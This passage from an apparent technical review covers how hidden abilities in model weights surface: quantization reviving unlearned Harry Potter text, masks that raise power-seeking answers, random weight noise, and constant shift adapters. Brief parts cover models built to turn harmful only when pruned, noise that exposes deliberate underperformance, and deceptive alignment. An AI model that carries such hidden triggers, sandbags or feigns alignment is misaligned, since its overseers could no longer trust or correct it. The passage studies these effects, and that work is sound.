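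The retrained model, which never saw the novels, is the essential control. Rounding barely changed its score, so rounding alone does not produce the novels. Across the methods that protect other knowledge, Zhang and colleagues estimate that models retained 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits. Two other, more elaborate rounding methods gave similar results on a set of news articles.

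The explanation is that unlearning changes the weights very little. With N bits, the spacing between permitted values is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group being rounded. If that is 200, the spacing is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8. Suppose that unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, and most of the change survives. If weights fall at random positions between the permitted values, a change of size δ smaller than Δ survives with probability δ/Δ, which is 12 per cent for a change of 3 with a spacing of 25. *QUAIL* (2026) states the consequence for the whole network: if most changes are smaller than half the spacing, the rounded unlearned model behaves much like the rounded original.

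Rounding differs from masking in that it shifts most weights slightly, although it includes some pruning because it sets every weight smaller than half the spacing to zero. It also undoes much of both the intended forgetting and the damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep. In the experiment with news articles, one unlearning method had reduced the model's score on the knowledge it was meant to keep from 55.2 to 34.2. Rounding to 4 bits raised this to 47.7, almost exactly the score of the original model after the same rounding.

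Even so, this is a strong example of weights containing something that the whole network does not show in tests. The instruction "round to 4 bits" is short and contains nothing about Harry Potter, the retrained model rules out rounding as the source of the text, and people round weights this way in practice.

Later unlearning methods resist rounding better. To address the problem, Zhang and colleagues took larger steps in the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. For preference optimisation with related text, this reduced the score after 4-bit rounding from 66.0 to 0.0, but some versions lost other abilities. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score on the novels was 0.9 after 4-bit rounding, though the score on questions about forgotten news articles rose by 9 points to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a model retrained without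 the articles. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that makes forgetting less sensitive to small changes in the model's weights, so rounding is less likely to reverse it.

Recovery by rounding is therefore a weakness of particular unlearning methods, and researchers now test for it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which evaluates unlearning in models that process both images and text, includes three kinds of rounding among its standard stress tests. A model that passes them may still contain the knowledge, because other changes to the weights might restore it.

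In all of these experiments the hidden behaviour was left over from earlier training, but it can also be planted on purpose. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* that language models can be made to look benign until someone prunes them.

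## Behaviours found by masking trained models

Experiments on fine-tuning and unlearning start from an ability that the model is known to have had. Other researchers have searched for masks in ordinary trained models, where nobody had hidden anything, to learn what particular weights do and what else they can do. For example, *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting certain weights gives a language model a different personality. Whether such a result reveals something in the weights depends largely on how the researchers chose the mask.

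### Learning a mask over trained weights

Like edge-popup, methods for trained networks leave the weights unchanged and use SGD to adjust a score s for each one. They face the same difficulty, that a small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, got around this by adding noise and allowing values between zero and one during the search. For each weight, they drew a random number U between 0 and 1 and computed

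V = σ((log(U/(1 − U)) + s)/β)

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2V − 0.1))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how sharply it does so. The second line stretches the range slightly and clips it, so that m is often exactly zero or one. With β = 1 and s = 0, m is exactly zero in one draw out of twelve, exactly one in another, and somewhere in between in the remaining ten. Raising s to 3 makes m exactly one in about 65 per cent of draws and zero in fewer than 1 per cent.

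The search then adjusts the scores to minimise

average error of f(x; θ⊙m) on the task + λ × average probability that m is above zero

The first term favours masks that do the task well, the second favours masks that keep few weights, and λ sets the balance. At the end, a threshold turns every mask entry into zero or one. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same procedure to study how transformers handle new combinations of familiar parts.

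Other methods differ mainly in how they make each mask value zero or one. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used exact zeros and ones to run the network and a smooth approximation to update the scores. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used no random draws. They set each mask value to m = σ(βs), where s is its score, and raised β steadily during the search, which gradually pushed the values towards zero or one.

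A mask can also be computed with a formula, without a search. Wanda, for example, uses only the weights and some sample text, without testing how well the resulting subnetwork does a task. A learned mask can pick up far more information about a task, because the search corrects it over many steps using labelled examples. But a mask computed with a formula can also pick up information about a behaviour if the sample text consists of examples of it.

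### Which weights do which job

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks use separate weights for separate tasks. They trained small networks to add or multiply two two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, with an extra input specifying the operation. They then froze the weights and learned one mask from addition examples and another from multiplication examples. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask. The masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between.

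Each masked network was then tested on the other operation. In the simplest type of network, the subnetwork tended to perform the operation its mask was trained for, regardless of the instruction. For example, the addition subnetwork would tend to output 19 instead of 84 when instructed to multiply 12 by 7. The whole network does not add on inputs that call for multiplication, so addition is technically a latent function on those inputs. But it is hardly hidden, since changing the instruction makes the whole network add. In an LSTM, an older type of network that processes its input in steps, the subnetworks mostly gave invalid answers, which suggests that the two operations were more intertwined.

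Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask, deleting only the weights it had kept, to test whether the whole network relies on the same weights as the subnetwork. In one experiment, the networks computed two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. The table gives accuracy, averaged over ten runs. Guessing would score 1 per cent.

| Weights kept | Simple network: a + b | Simple network: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
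|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except that mask | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

In networks trained to compute two separate sums, removing the weights used for one sum left the other almost intact, so the networks had learned addition twice, in different sets of weights. In image classifiers, too, removing the weights that only one class needed mostly reduced accuracy on that class. A network without its aeroplane weights tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

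One skill can also depend on many separate groups of weights. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, then learned masks from only some combinations of commands. The subnetworks did much worse on the remaining combinations, although these followed the same rules and the whole network had learned them. So a mask learned from narrow examples may capture how the network handles those examples rather than the general skill.

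### A control that changed the result

Lepori and colleagues applied the inversion test to the parts of a single task. They trained networks to pick which of four images broke a rule, such as "one shape is inside the other and touching it". A network might check "inside" and "touching" separately, or it might only detect the combination. They learned a mask for each part and tested the resulting subnetwork on cases that depended on that part and on cases that depended on the other. If the network handles the parts separately, the "inside" subnetwork should perform better on the "inside" cases than on the "touching" cases, and deleting it should reduce performance more on the "inside" cases.

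Lepori and colleagues tested two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, and a small version of the language model BERT, which did similar tasks on grammar. In every case, the subnetworks were significantly better at their own part of the task. But they also found subnetworks that could do one part and not the other when they ran the same search on networks with random weights. Finding such subnetworks is therefore weak evidence of what the trained network had learned.

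The deletion test was more informative. Deleting the subnetwork from a random ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to chance on everything, and deleting it from a random BERT often harmed the wrong part of the task more. Many of the trained networks showed the expected pattern. For ResNet-50, three of the six results differed significantly from those of a random network: both parts of a rule about "inside" and the number of shapes, and the "touching" part of a rule about touching and number. The results for "inside and touching", the researchers' main example, did not.

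The comparison still slightly favours the trained networks. For each trained network and each part of the task, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of search settings and kept the one for which the deletion test best separated the two parts on held-out data. They reused those settings for the random networks instead of tuning them separately, so some of the remaining difference could come from tuning.

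*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes the evidence that networks divide into functional modules as mixed, and examines whether networks that learn several navigation tasks do so. Mask searches of this kind can find only the functions that researchers think to specify. For example, finding a mask for "inside" requires examples labelled by whether one shape is inside another.

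### Revealing a skill or teaching one

The same search can show what a model has learned or teach it something new. Cao and colleagues applied it to BERT, an early language model from Google, to find out what the model had learned. They used masks as an alternative to ordinary probes, which can learn a task themselves because they add new weights. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, working out which words in a sentence depend on which, and finding names of people, places and organisations.

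The important comparison is with a case where the model cannot have learned the answer, as in Hewitt and Liang's work with random labels. Cao and colleagues repeated each search on a BERT with random weights in every layer above its word embeddings, and on one whose embeddings were random too. The table compares masks over whole neurons to a standard probe with one hidden layer.

| Task and method | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | All random |
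|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech, probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Word dependencies, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Word dependencies, probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names, probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Masks did better than probes on the trained model in all three tasks. The trained layers added only about six points on parts of speech, because the word alone is usually enough to tell. They added about 33 points on word dependencies, which is much better evidence that BERT's layers contain something useful for the task. On a fully random model, masks were worse than probes at recognising names but slightly better on parts of speech.

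Cao and colleagues also tried much smaller masks, with one entry for each of 72 weight matrices instead of one per neuron. Such a mask carries only 72 bits, too few to supply much of the skill, yet accuracy at identifying parts of speech and word dependencies remained high. However, BERT does not label words by itself, so the method also trains a new output layer on the labelled examples, and the 72 bits do not include that layer. The result is evidence that BERT's activations contain the information, but not that BERT has a hidden word-labelling behaviour.

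In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) adapted models to new tasks by selecting which weights to keep, without changing their values. They gave each weight in the masked layers a random score and kept those above a threshold, which at first removed about 5 per cent of these weights. They then adjusted the scores using labelled examples of the new task. On each of eleven tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and choosing how a passage continues, masked BERT scored within 0.7 points of fully fine-tuned BERT. The largest gap for any model was nine points, for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on a task with only 2,500 training examples.

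Zhao and colleagues found that different random starting scores led to different masks of BERT that worked about equally well, and that even similar tasks had quite different masks. This weakens the case that BERT already contained a classifier for each of the eleven tasks. When they moved in a straight line from the weights of a fine-tuned model to those of a masked one, accuracy stayed high all the way, so masking and fine-tuning seem to reach the same region of good solutions. This supports Zhou and colleagues' view that masking is a form of training.

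The pretrained weights also matter. Starting with 95 per cent of them deleted gave poor results on the four tasks tested, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the loss of pretrained knowledge. Most likely, the weights supply general knowledge of language and the mask adapts them to the task. The experiments do not measure how much each contributes, because they mainly compared masking with fine-tuning and not with masks over random weights.

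### Subnetworks that do better than the whole

A classifier can learn misleading patterns from its training data. If cows in the training photographs nearly always stand on grass, it may learn to recognise grass and then fail on a cow on a beach. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) reported in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* that networks biased in this way still contain unbiased subnetworks, which do better than the whole network on data that differ from the training data. They call this the functional lottery ticket hypothesis. Unlike the original lottery ticket hypothesis, it concerns performance on such data.

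Such a network may use both shape and background on every photograph, with background usually deciding the answer, rather than contain a hidden cow detector. Deleting the weights that respond to background would then make the answer depend on shape, and the resulting cow detector would be an assembled function. A mask search that uses photographs of cows on beaches can also learn from them which cues to drop, so its success would need to be compared with that of the same search on random weights.

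### Personality subnetworks

Ye and colleagues' masks come from a formula and involve no training. For each personality, or persona, they ran 128 sentences of matching text through the model and scored every weight by

S_ij = |w_ij| × A_j

where w_ij is the weight from input j to output i and A_j is the average absolute value of input j over the persona's text. They kept the highest-scoring weights for each output and deleted the rest, typically 60 per cent. This is almost the same as Wanda, except that the text is in one persona's style and the aim is to change the model's behaviour. A second version, called Sparse, borrows its scoring from SparseGPT and takes account of how much each input varies.

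For opposed personas, such as an AI that seeks power and one that rejects it, a contrastive version scores each weight by how differently the two behave:

S_ij = |w_ij| × φ((μ⁺_j − μ⁻_j) / (√(v⁺_j + v⁻_j) + ε))

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations on the two personas' texts, v⁺ and v⁻ are their variances, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The function φ can be ReLU. If an input averages 3 on power-seeking text and 1 on power-rejecting text, and both variances are 2, the fraction is 2/√4 = 1. A weight of 0.5 on that input scores 0.5 for the power-seeking persona and zero for the other. Ye and colleagues then assign each weight to the persona with the higher score, so that it can belong to only one of the two masks.

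The method was tested on Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, using three kinds of test. One used questions from Anthropic with two possible answers, only one of which fits the persona. The table gives the share of matching answers for Llama-2-13B. "Retrieval" means adding relevant examples to the prompt.

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% |
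| Retrieval | 45.5% | 50.5% | 64.5% |
| Wanda-style mask | 51.5% | 54.5% | 89.0% |
| Sparse mask | 52.0% | 58.5% | 84.5% |
| Wanda-style, contrastive | 54.0% | 66.0% | 95.0% |
| Sparse, contrastive | 56.5% | 64.5% | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% | 97.5% |

The other two models showed similar patterns on power and wealth. With the best mask, Llama-3-8B reached 60.5 per cent on power-seeking and Qwen2.5-14B reached 58.0, compared with 45.5 and 44.5 when prompted.

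Ye and colleagues also made masks for the 16 types of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, which places people on four scales, such as introvert or extravert, but is not a validated psychological test. At best, 75 per cent of the masks produced the intended type. The failures included INFJ and INFP, which differ only on the last scale, and ISTJ and ESTJ, which differ only on the first. In the upper layers, the activations for the two types in each pair pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 or more.

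In Llama-2-13B, masks for opposite ends of a scale differed in only about 1 per cent of their entries, from 0.75 per cent for intuition against sensing to 1.34 per cent for introversion against extraversion. Such small differences are unsurprising because every score includes the size of the weight, which is the same for all personas. One per cent is still about 130 million weights, so the difference could matter. But the masks share nearly all their deletions, and these may have effects unrelated to personality.

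### Were the personalities hidden?

Ye and colleagues conclude that personas are "already embedded" in the model's parameters. This is plausible in one sense, because the formula is short, the 128 sentences contain at most about a million bits, and an untrained language model could not answer the questions sensibly under any such mask. But the sentences are examples of the persona, so they also provide information about what to produce.

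However, the whole model already shows these personas, so they are not latent functions. With a prompt, Llama-2-13B gave the power-seeking answer to 41 per cent of the questions. The masks only changed how often an existing behaviour appeared. Language models can also play all 16 personality types when asked, at least in how they describe themselves.

The size of the change in power-seeking is also uncertain. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and the prompted model scored only 41.0. A mask that merely damaged the model would make its answers more random and move the score towards 50, which could account for 9 of the 15.5 points gained. The masked model's score of 56.5 is also barely distinguishable from chance. All the scores are multiples of 0.5, as they would be on a test of 200 questions, where guessing would usually score between 43 and 57 per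 cent. Damage is a much poorer explanation for the hallucination result, where scores rose from 58.5 to 96.0 per cent, or for the 66.0 per cent on wealth-seeking.

The test of general ability does little to rule out damage from pruning. Pruning lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 37.8 to 36.2 per cent at worst, and its score on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, from 67.5 to 65.3. These losses are small, but the unpruned model's MMLU score was only about 13 points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall. The test also used the Myers–Briggs masks, not the power-seeking ones.

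Ye and colleagues did not run a random-weights control or test a random mask of the same sparsity. For this method, the most useful control would be a mask made by the same formula from neutral text. That mask would delete mostly the same weights and do similar damage, so any difference between its effect on the answers and the persona mask's effect would come from the persona's text. Testing the power-rejecting mask on the same questions would serve a similar purpose.

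Ye and colleagues tested cause and effect in one experiment. They applied the INFP mask to Llama-3-8B, whose usual type is ENFJ, and then restored the deleted weights in one part of the model at a time. Restoring an attention matrix in the first layer made little difference. Restoring a matrix in an early feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, moved several scores back towards the original type and reversed the perceiving–judging score from 15–4 to 6–13. The deletions in that block therefore contributed to the change in scores, but they may have done so through general damage unrelated to INFP, which restoring the weights would also repair.

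Some of the other figures need checking. In a role-playing test with scripts from five stories, the prompted scores of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B are identical to two decimal places on every script, which suggests a mistake in one of the rows. With the Wanda-style method, the masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking share only 40 per cent of the weights that either one keeps. This is hard to reconcile with the masks for opposite personality types, which differ in about 1 per cent of their entries.

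Companies that prune a model must choose some text on which to measure its activations, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that this choice can unintentionally change the model's behaviour. This practical implication may be more important than the claim about hidden personalities.

### Skills without a place of their own

The idea of a personality subnetwork suggests that a behaviour occupies its own part of the model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested a similar assumption in *On the creation of narrow AI* by trying to cut general networks down to a single skill. If each skill had its own neurons, they could do this by keeping those neurons and deleting the rest.

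The first experiments used an artificial task that combines simple skills into harder ones. The input is a string of ones and zeros. Six of the digits are switches, and each switch has three of the other eighteen digits assigned to it. When one switch is on, the network must output whether its three digits contain an odd number of ones. When three are on, the network must output whether their nine digits together contain an odd number of ones. The network learned two such combinations, one for the first three switches and one for the last three.

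Michaud and colleagues then tried to keep the first combination and remove the second. They scored each neuron by how much deleting it changed the error on the first combination, deleted the lowest-scoring neurons, and briefly retrained what was left. Often, even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the first combination, a little retraining recovered part of the second. How entangled the two combinations were varied greatly with the random starting weights, and in some networks they separated cleanly. Further training on the first combination, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, separated them much more reliably, and the second combination then did not come back at any level of pruning.

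They also tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to the single skill of predicting Python code. Measuring the effect of deleting every neuron separately would take too long, so they estimated it with

S_g = |Σ θ_i · ∂L/∂θ_i|

where the sum covers all the weights attached to neuron g and L is the error on Python code. Deleting the lowest-scoring neurons quickly made the model worse, but further training on Python restored its performance. After a moderate amount of that training, models that had lost neurons at random did about as well as models that had lost the lowest-scoring ones. If the model has a distinct set of Python neurons, this method did not find it.

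The result does not rule out separate subnetworks made of individual weights. Csordás and colleagues point out that two functions can use the same neurons but different weights, and deleting those neurons would then harm both. The retraining also hides whatever advantage the better-chosen neurons had at first. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better. They did not test whether the pruned language models had lost their other abilities.

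Even so, the findings are consistent with the personality results, in which masks for opposite types were about 99 per cent the same, and with Zhao and colleagues' finding that many different masks work for the same task. Deleting weights can change what a model does without isolating a part that was responsible for the new behaviour. The wrappers left by fine-tuning may be unusual in being confined to a few neurons.

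## Abilities brought out by random weight changes and constant shifts

Besides masking, researchers have added a little random noise to every weight. They have also left the weights unchanged and added the same fixed numbers to the activations on every input. Either method can greatly raise a language model's scores. Random noise contains no information about a task, and a few fixed numbers contain little, so these gains may appear to show that the ability was already in the weights.

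### Random changes to every weight

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, improved language models by guessing. Their method, RandOpt, works as follows:

1. Take the trained weights θ and draw N random seeds, typically 5,000.
2. For each seed, generate a list ε of normally distributed random numbers, one per weight, and form the changed weights θ + σε, where σ is between 0.001 and 0.003.
3. Score each changed model on 200 examples of the task.
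4. Keep the best K models, typically 50.
5. Put each new question to all K models and return the most common answer.

One would expect a random change to billions of weights to do harm. To see how often it helps, Gan and Isola defined the solution density

δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the model's score on a task and m is the improvement required. With m = 0, this is the share of random changes that leave the score at least as high as before. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 0 to 64 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, as models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent. Changes that helped with one task often hurt performance on others, and this specialisation also increased with size. Gan and Isola concluded that a "thicket" of task experts surrounds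 the weights of a large trained model.

The table gives some of their accuracy figures for instruction-tuned models. "Voting alone" means taking the most common of 50 answers from the unchanged model. GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method.

| Model and task | Unchanged | Voting alone | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.1% | 0.3% | 13.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0% | 12.8% | 32.6% | 58.4% |
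| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8% | 25.6% | 10.0% | 63.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 64.8% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 82.5% | 83.2% | 87.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 81.4% | 87.0% | 89.5% |

The comparison with GRPO is uneven because RandOpt gets 50 votes per question and GRPO gets one answer. When models trained with GRPO also voted, they reached about 79 per cent on Countdown with OLMo, much closer to RandOpt's 85. Some of RandOpt's gains are superficial. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had answered correctly but in a form the marking program rejected. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

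RandOpt's gains depend on both model size and prior training. It did nothing for GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters and little for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the gains on Countdown grew quickly from about 1.5 billion parameters. Models with untrained weights scored close to zero at every size, even with RandOpt, so random search alone does not produce the skill. Gan and Isola also considered whether the noise was undoing deliberate underperformance, which auditors use noise to detect. They rejected this explanation because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo, whose training data and methods are public.

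One experiment on where thickets come from trained a small network to continue curves. The network received the last few values of a curve and predicted the next one, and feeding its predictions back in produced a longer continuation. The experiment then tested 1,000 random weight changes on a straight line. In an untrained network, the changes barely affected the output. A network trained only on straight lines already continued the line almost perfectly, so no change could improve it. A network trained on a mixture of lines, sine waves, sawtooth waves and other shapes continued the line badly. Random changes made it produce many different continuations of the kinds it had seen in training, and the best few followed the line closely. In this small case, the random changes switched the network between kinds of continuation it had already learned.

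### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then asked whether they depended on changing the weights. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, at each step. In the simplest form of decoding, it outputs the token with the highest score. Dufour and colleagues left the weights alone and added a list of random numbers to these scores:

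ℓ′ = ℓ + σε

Here ℓ is the list of logits and ε has one random number per token. Each variant uses the same ε at every step and on every question, so it has a slight, lasting preference for some tokens over others. The bias can change only which token comes next, not how the network processes a given text. The rest of the method is the same as in RandOpt.

The comparison below used Gan and Isola's code, with 5,000 candidates for each method. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and the USPTO task is to classify chemical reactions by type.

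| Model and task | Unchanged | Random weight changes | Random output bias | Voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 13.7% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, USPTO | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

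Random weight changes and a constant output bias did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The bias was significantly better on three arithmetic tasks and significantly worse on three that involved chemistry or putting the sentences of a story in order. In a separate experiment with 1,000 candidates, the bias had a larger lead on MATH-500, scoring 81.3 per cent against 74.7 per cent for weight changes, but weight changes reached 80.7 per cent when the search grew to 5,000 candidates.

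Voting alone did about as well as either method on several tasks. This contradicts Gan and Isola's result for OLMo on Countdown, where voting raised accuracy only to 66.8 per cent, compared with 92.0 per cent here. The unchanged model scored similarly in both papers, so the difference may come from how each group sampled the answers. The discrepancy matters because the argument for nearby experts relied partly on voting alone being weak.

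Voting can help a great deal even if no single variant is better than the original. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time and any particular wrong answer at most 10 per cent of the time. A single attempt usually fails, but the most common of 50 answers is almost always right.

Something like this seems to have happened with OLMo on Countdown. The best single changed model gained 11 points on the examples used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. In a check on pairs of changed models, those that passed selection averaged 69.7 per cent on new questions, compared with 69.4 for randomly picked changes and 67.7 for the original model. A vote among 50 changed models exceeded 90 per cent. On this task, selection therefore found hardly any experts, and nearly all of the gain came from the vote.

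Selection matters more for weak models, as the Qwen2.5-1.5B row shows, but it can also favour trivial answers. On USPTO, both methods brought all three Qwen models to exactly 31.9 per cent, the score for naming the most common reaction type every time. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by more than 25 points but is no evidence of skill in chemistry.

Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure near the trained weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters. Gan and Isola's density measurements went up to 32 billion and involved no voting. However, a change with no real effect would still leave the score at or above its old value about half the time by chance, so densities of 60 and 64 per cent are only modestly above chance. The share of changes that raised accuracy by at least five points also grew with model size, which is better evidence for thickets.

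### One vector for every input

An output bias is a constant, the same on every input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, asked how much of ordinary fine-tuning comes down to constants inside the network. They mainly studied LoRA, which leaves each weight matrix W as it is and trains a small additional matrix ΔW. If z(x) is the list of activations that enters the matrix on input x, LoRA adds ΔWz(x) to what comes out. Let μ be the average of z(x) over many inputs. Then

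ΔWz(x) = ΔWμ + ΔW(z(x) − μ)

The first term is the part of the adaptation that is the same for every input. The second is the input-specific part, which averages to zero across inputs. For example, if LoRA adds (3, 1) on one input and (3, −1) on another, the shared part is (3, 0) and the input-specific parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their squared lengths are 9 and 1, so the shared part accounts for 90 per cent of the total squared length. In the real adapters, it accounted for 89 per cent on average.

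A part can be large without mattering much, so Gröger and colleagues ran each adapter with only one of the two parts. They used 18 models from seven families and 26 benchmarks, covering 17 tasks with labelled answers and nine behaviours. The table gives the share of the adapter's improvement that remained.

| What the adapter learned | Shared part alone | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks, such as answering science questions | 85% | 61% |
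| Four styles, such as French or a pirate's voice | 88% | 33% |
| Three operations, such as copying the input | 92% | 57% |
| An arbitrary letter cipher | 84% | 33% |
| An arbitrary lookup table | 64% | 19% |

On the 17 tasks, the two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so either part can often produce much of the gain alone. Two other ways of removing the shared part left 84 and 75 per cent of the gain. The shared part is therefore usually enough, but not always necessary.

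If a constant shift is enough, it should be possible to learn one directly. Gröger and colleagues trained a shift adapter, which adds a vector b_ℓ to the activations after each layer ℓ. The vector is the same at every position and for every input. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 0.620 for the unadapted models, 0.718 with full fine-tuning, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.746 with the shift adapter. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has 43,008 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

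A constant can have different effects on different inputs because later layers combine it with values computed from the input. For example, the silent unit described earlier computes ReLU(b − 10), and adding 10 to the sum inside the unit makes it output b. The added 10 contains no information about b, which the existing weights already bring into the sum.

### Ciphers and lookup tables

A constant could also work by storing answers. The cipher and the lookup table test for this, because a model could not have learned their contents in its original training. The lookup table assigns an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet, and the model must respond with the word assigned to the first letter of its input.

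Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on examples covering eight of the 26 letters. On new inputs, the adapted models were right 28 per cent of the time when the first letter was one of those eight, and 0.1 per cent of the time otherwise. By contrast, shift adapters trained on only eight examples of a style or operation achieved 59 per cent of the improvement in style and 68 per cent of the improvement on operations that they did with 80 examples. These improvements were on inputs that were not in the training data, so the adapters had not simply stored the examples.

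A constant shift can store some information, but not much. Given longer tables, shift adapters answered correctly for as many as 216 of 300 entries, but only 115 of 500. Even the smallest LoRA learned 95 per cent of the 500. Because a shift adapter can memorise about 200 facts, a score that matches LoRA's is not enough to show that the model already had the ability.

As another control, Gröger and colleagues compared checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2-7B, trying to make the model answer in 42 languages with non-Latin scripts at each one. They used the same architecture, examples and methods, so only the weights differed. After 9 billion tokens of training, LoRA succeeded with 40 or 41 of the languages and the shift adapter with five or six. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter succeeded with 38 to 41. LoRA could apparently add something that the early weights lacked, whereas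 the shift adapter worked only after training had supplied most of the ability.

### Small changes and familiar behaviours

These results are stronger evidence of latent ability than most learned masks are, because the changes take fewer bits to describe. Specifying which 50 of RandOpt's 5,000 numbered candidates to use takes about 400 bits, and the random numbers are unrelated to the task. The shift adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B takes at most about 690,000 bits at 16 bits per number, while a mask that deletes a freely chosen 1 per cent of the same model's weights takes about 120 million bits. Most of the skill must come from the model's earlier training, since the changes add so little information and work much worse on untrained or barely trained weights.

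The unchanged OLMo-3-7B already solved about two-thirds of the Countdown problems, so RandOpt made an existing skill more reliable rather than revealing a hidden one. The shift adapter's gains were uneven. Averaged over the 18 models, accuracy rose from 51 to 99 per cent at sorting encyclopaedia entries by topic, but only from 51 to 54 per cent on medical exam questions and from 21 to 28 per cent on graduate-level questions. This suggests that the constant shift mostly helped the models use what they knew in the way the task required, and did little where they lacked the knowledge.

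The styles come closer to latent functions. LoRA training raised the share of test questions answered in French from under 1 per cent to between 67 and 100 per cent, depending on the model. But the training examples were the model's own answers when instructed to write in French, so a prompt could already produce the behaviour, as with the personality subnetworks.

Gröger and colleagues also used their results to explain thickets. In their account, each ability has a region of internal states that brings it out, and a random weight change produces an expert when it pushes the model into that region, so wider regions should be easier to hit. They estimated each region's width by stretching, shrinking and rotating a trained shift until it lost half its effect. Then they tried 300 random weight changes at several noise levels for each of the nine behaviours in each model, kept the best 20 and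 tested them on new inputs. This produced at least one expert in 17 per cent of cases in the widest quarter of regions, and none in the narrowest quarter.

The correlation supports their account, but the low success rates also fit Dufour and colleagues' objection. In ten of the 18 models, random changes produced no expert for any of the nine behaviours. On GSM8K they produced experts in 12 models, but on average only about one in five of the selected candidates still improved on new questions. Random changes can evidently help with a task that a model can already partly do, but they rarely bring out a behaviour that is absent without a prompt. Trained constants bring out such behaviours much more often, but the models could already perform those styles and operations on request.

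## The argument that untrained networks already contain deceptive agents

In most of the experiments on trained models, the behaviours that appeared had come from earlier training. But in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Abram Demski argued that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that networks contain deceptive agents even before training, when their weights are still random. If so, safety methods that only try to keep deception from arising during training would begin too late.

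### What counts as deception

Evan Hubinger uses "deceptive alignment", the usual term in AI safety, for a model that has its own goal and behaves well in training only because that helps it pursue the goal later. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger described deceptive alignment as the source of most of the existential risk from AI.
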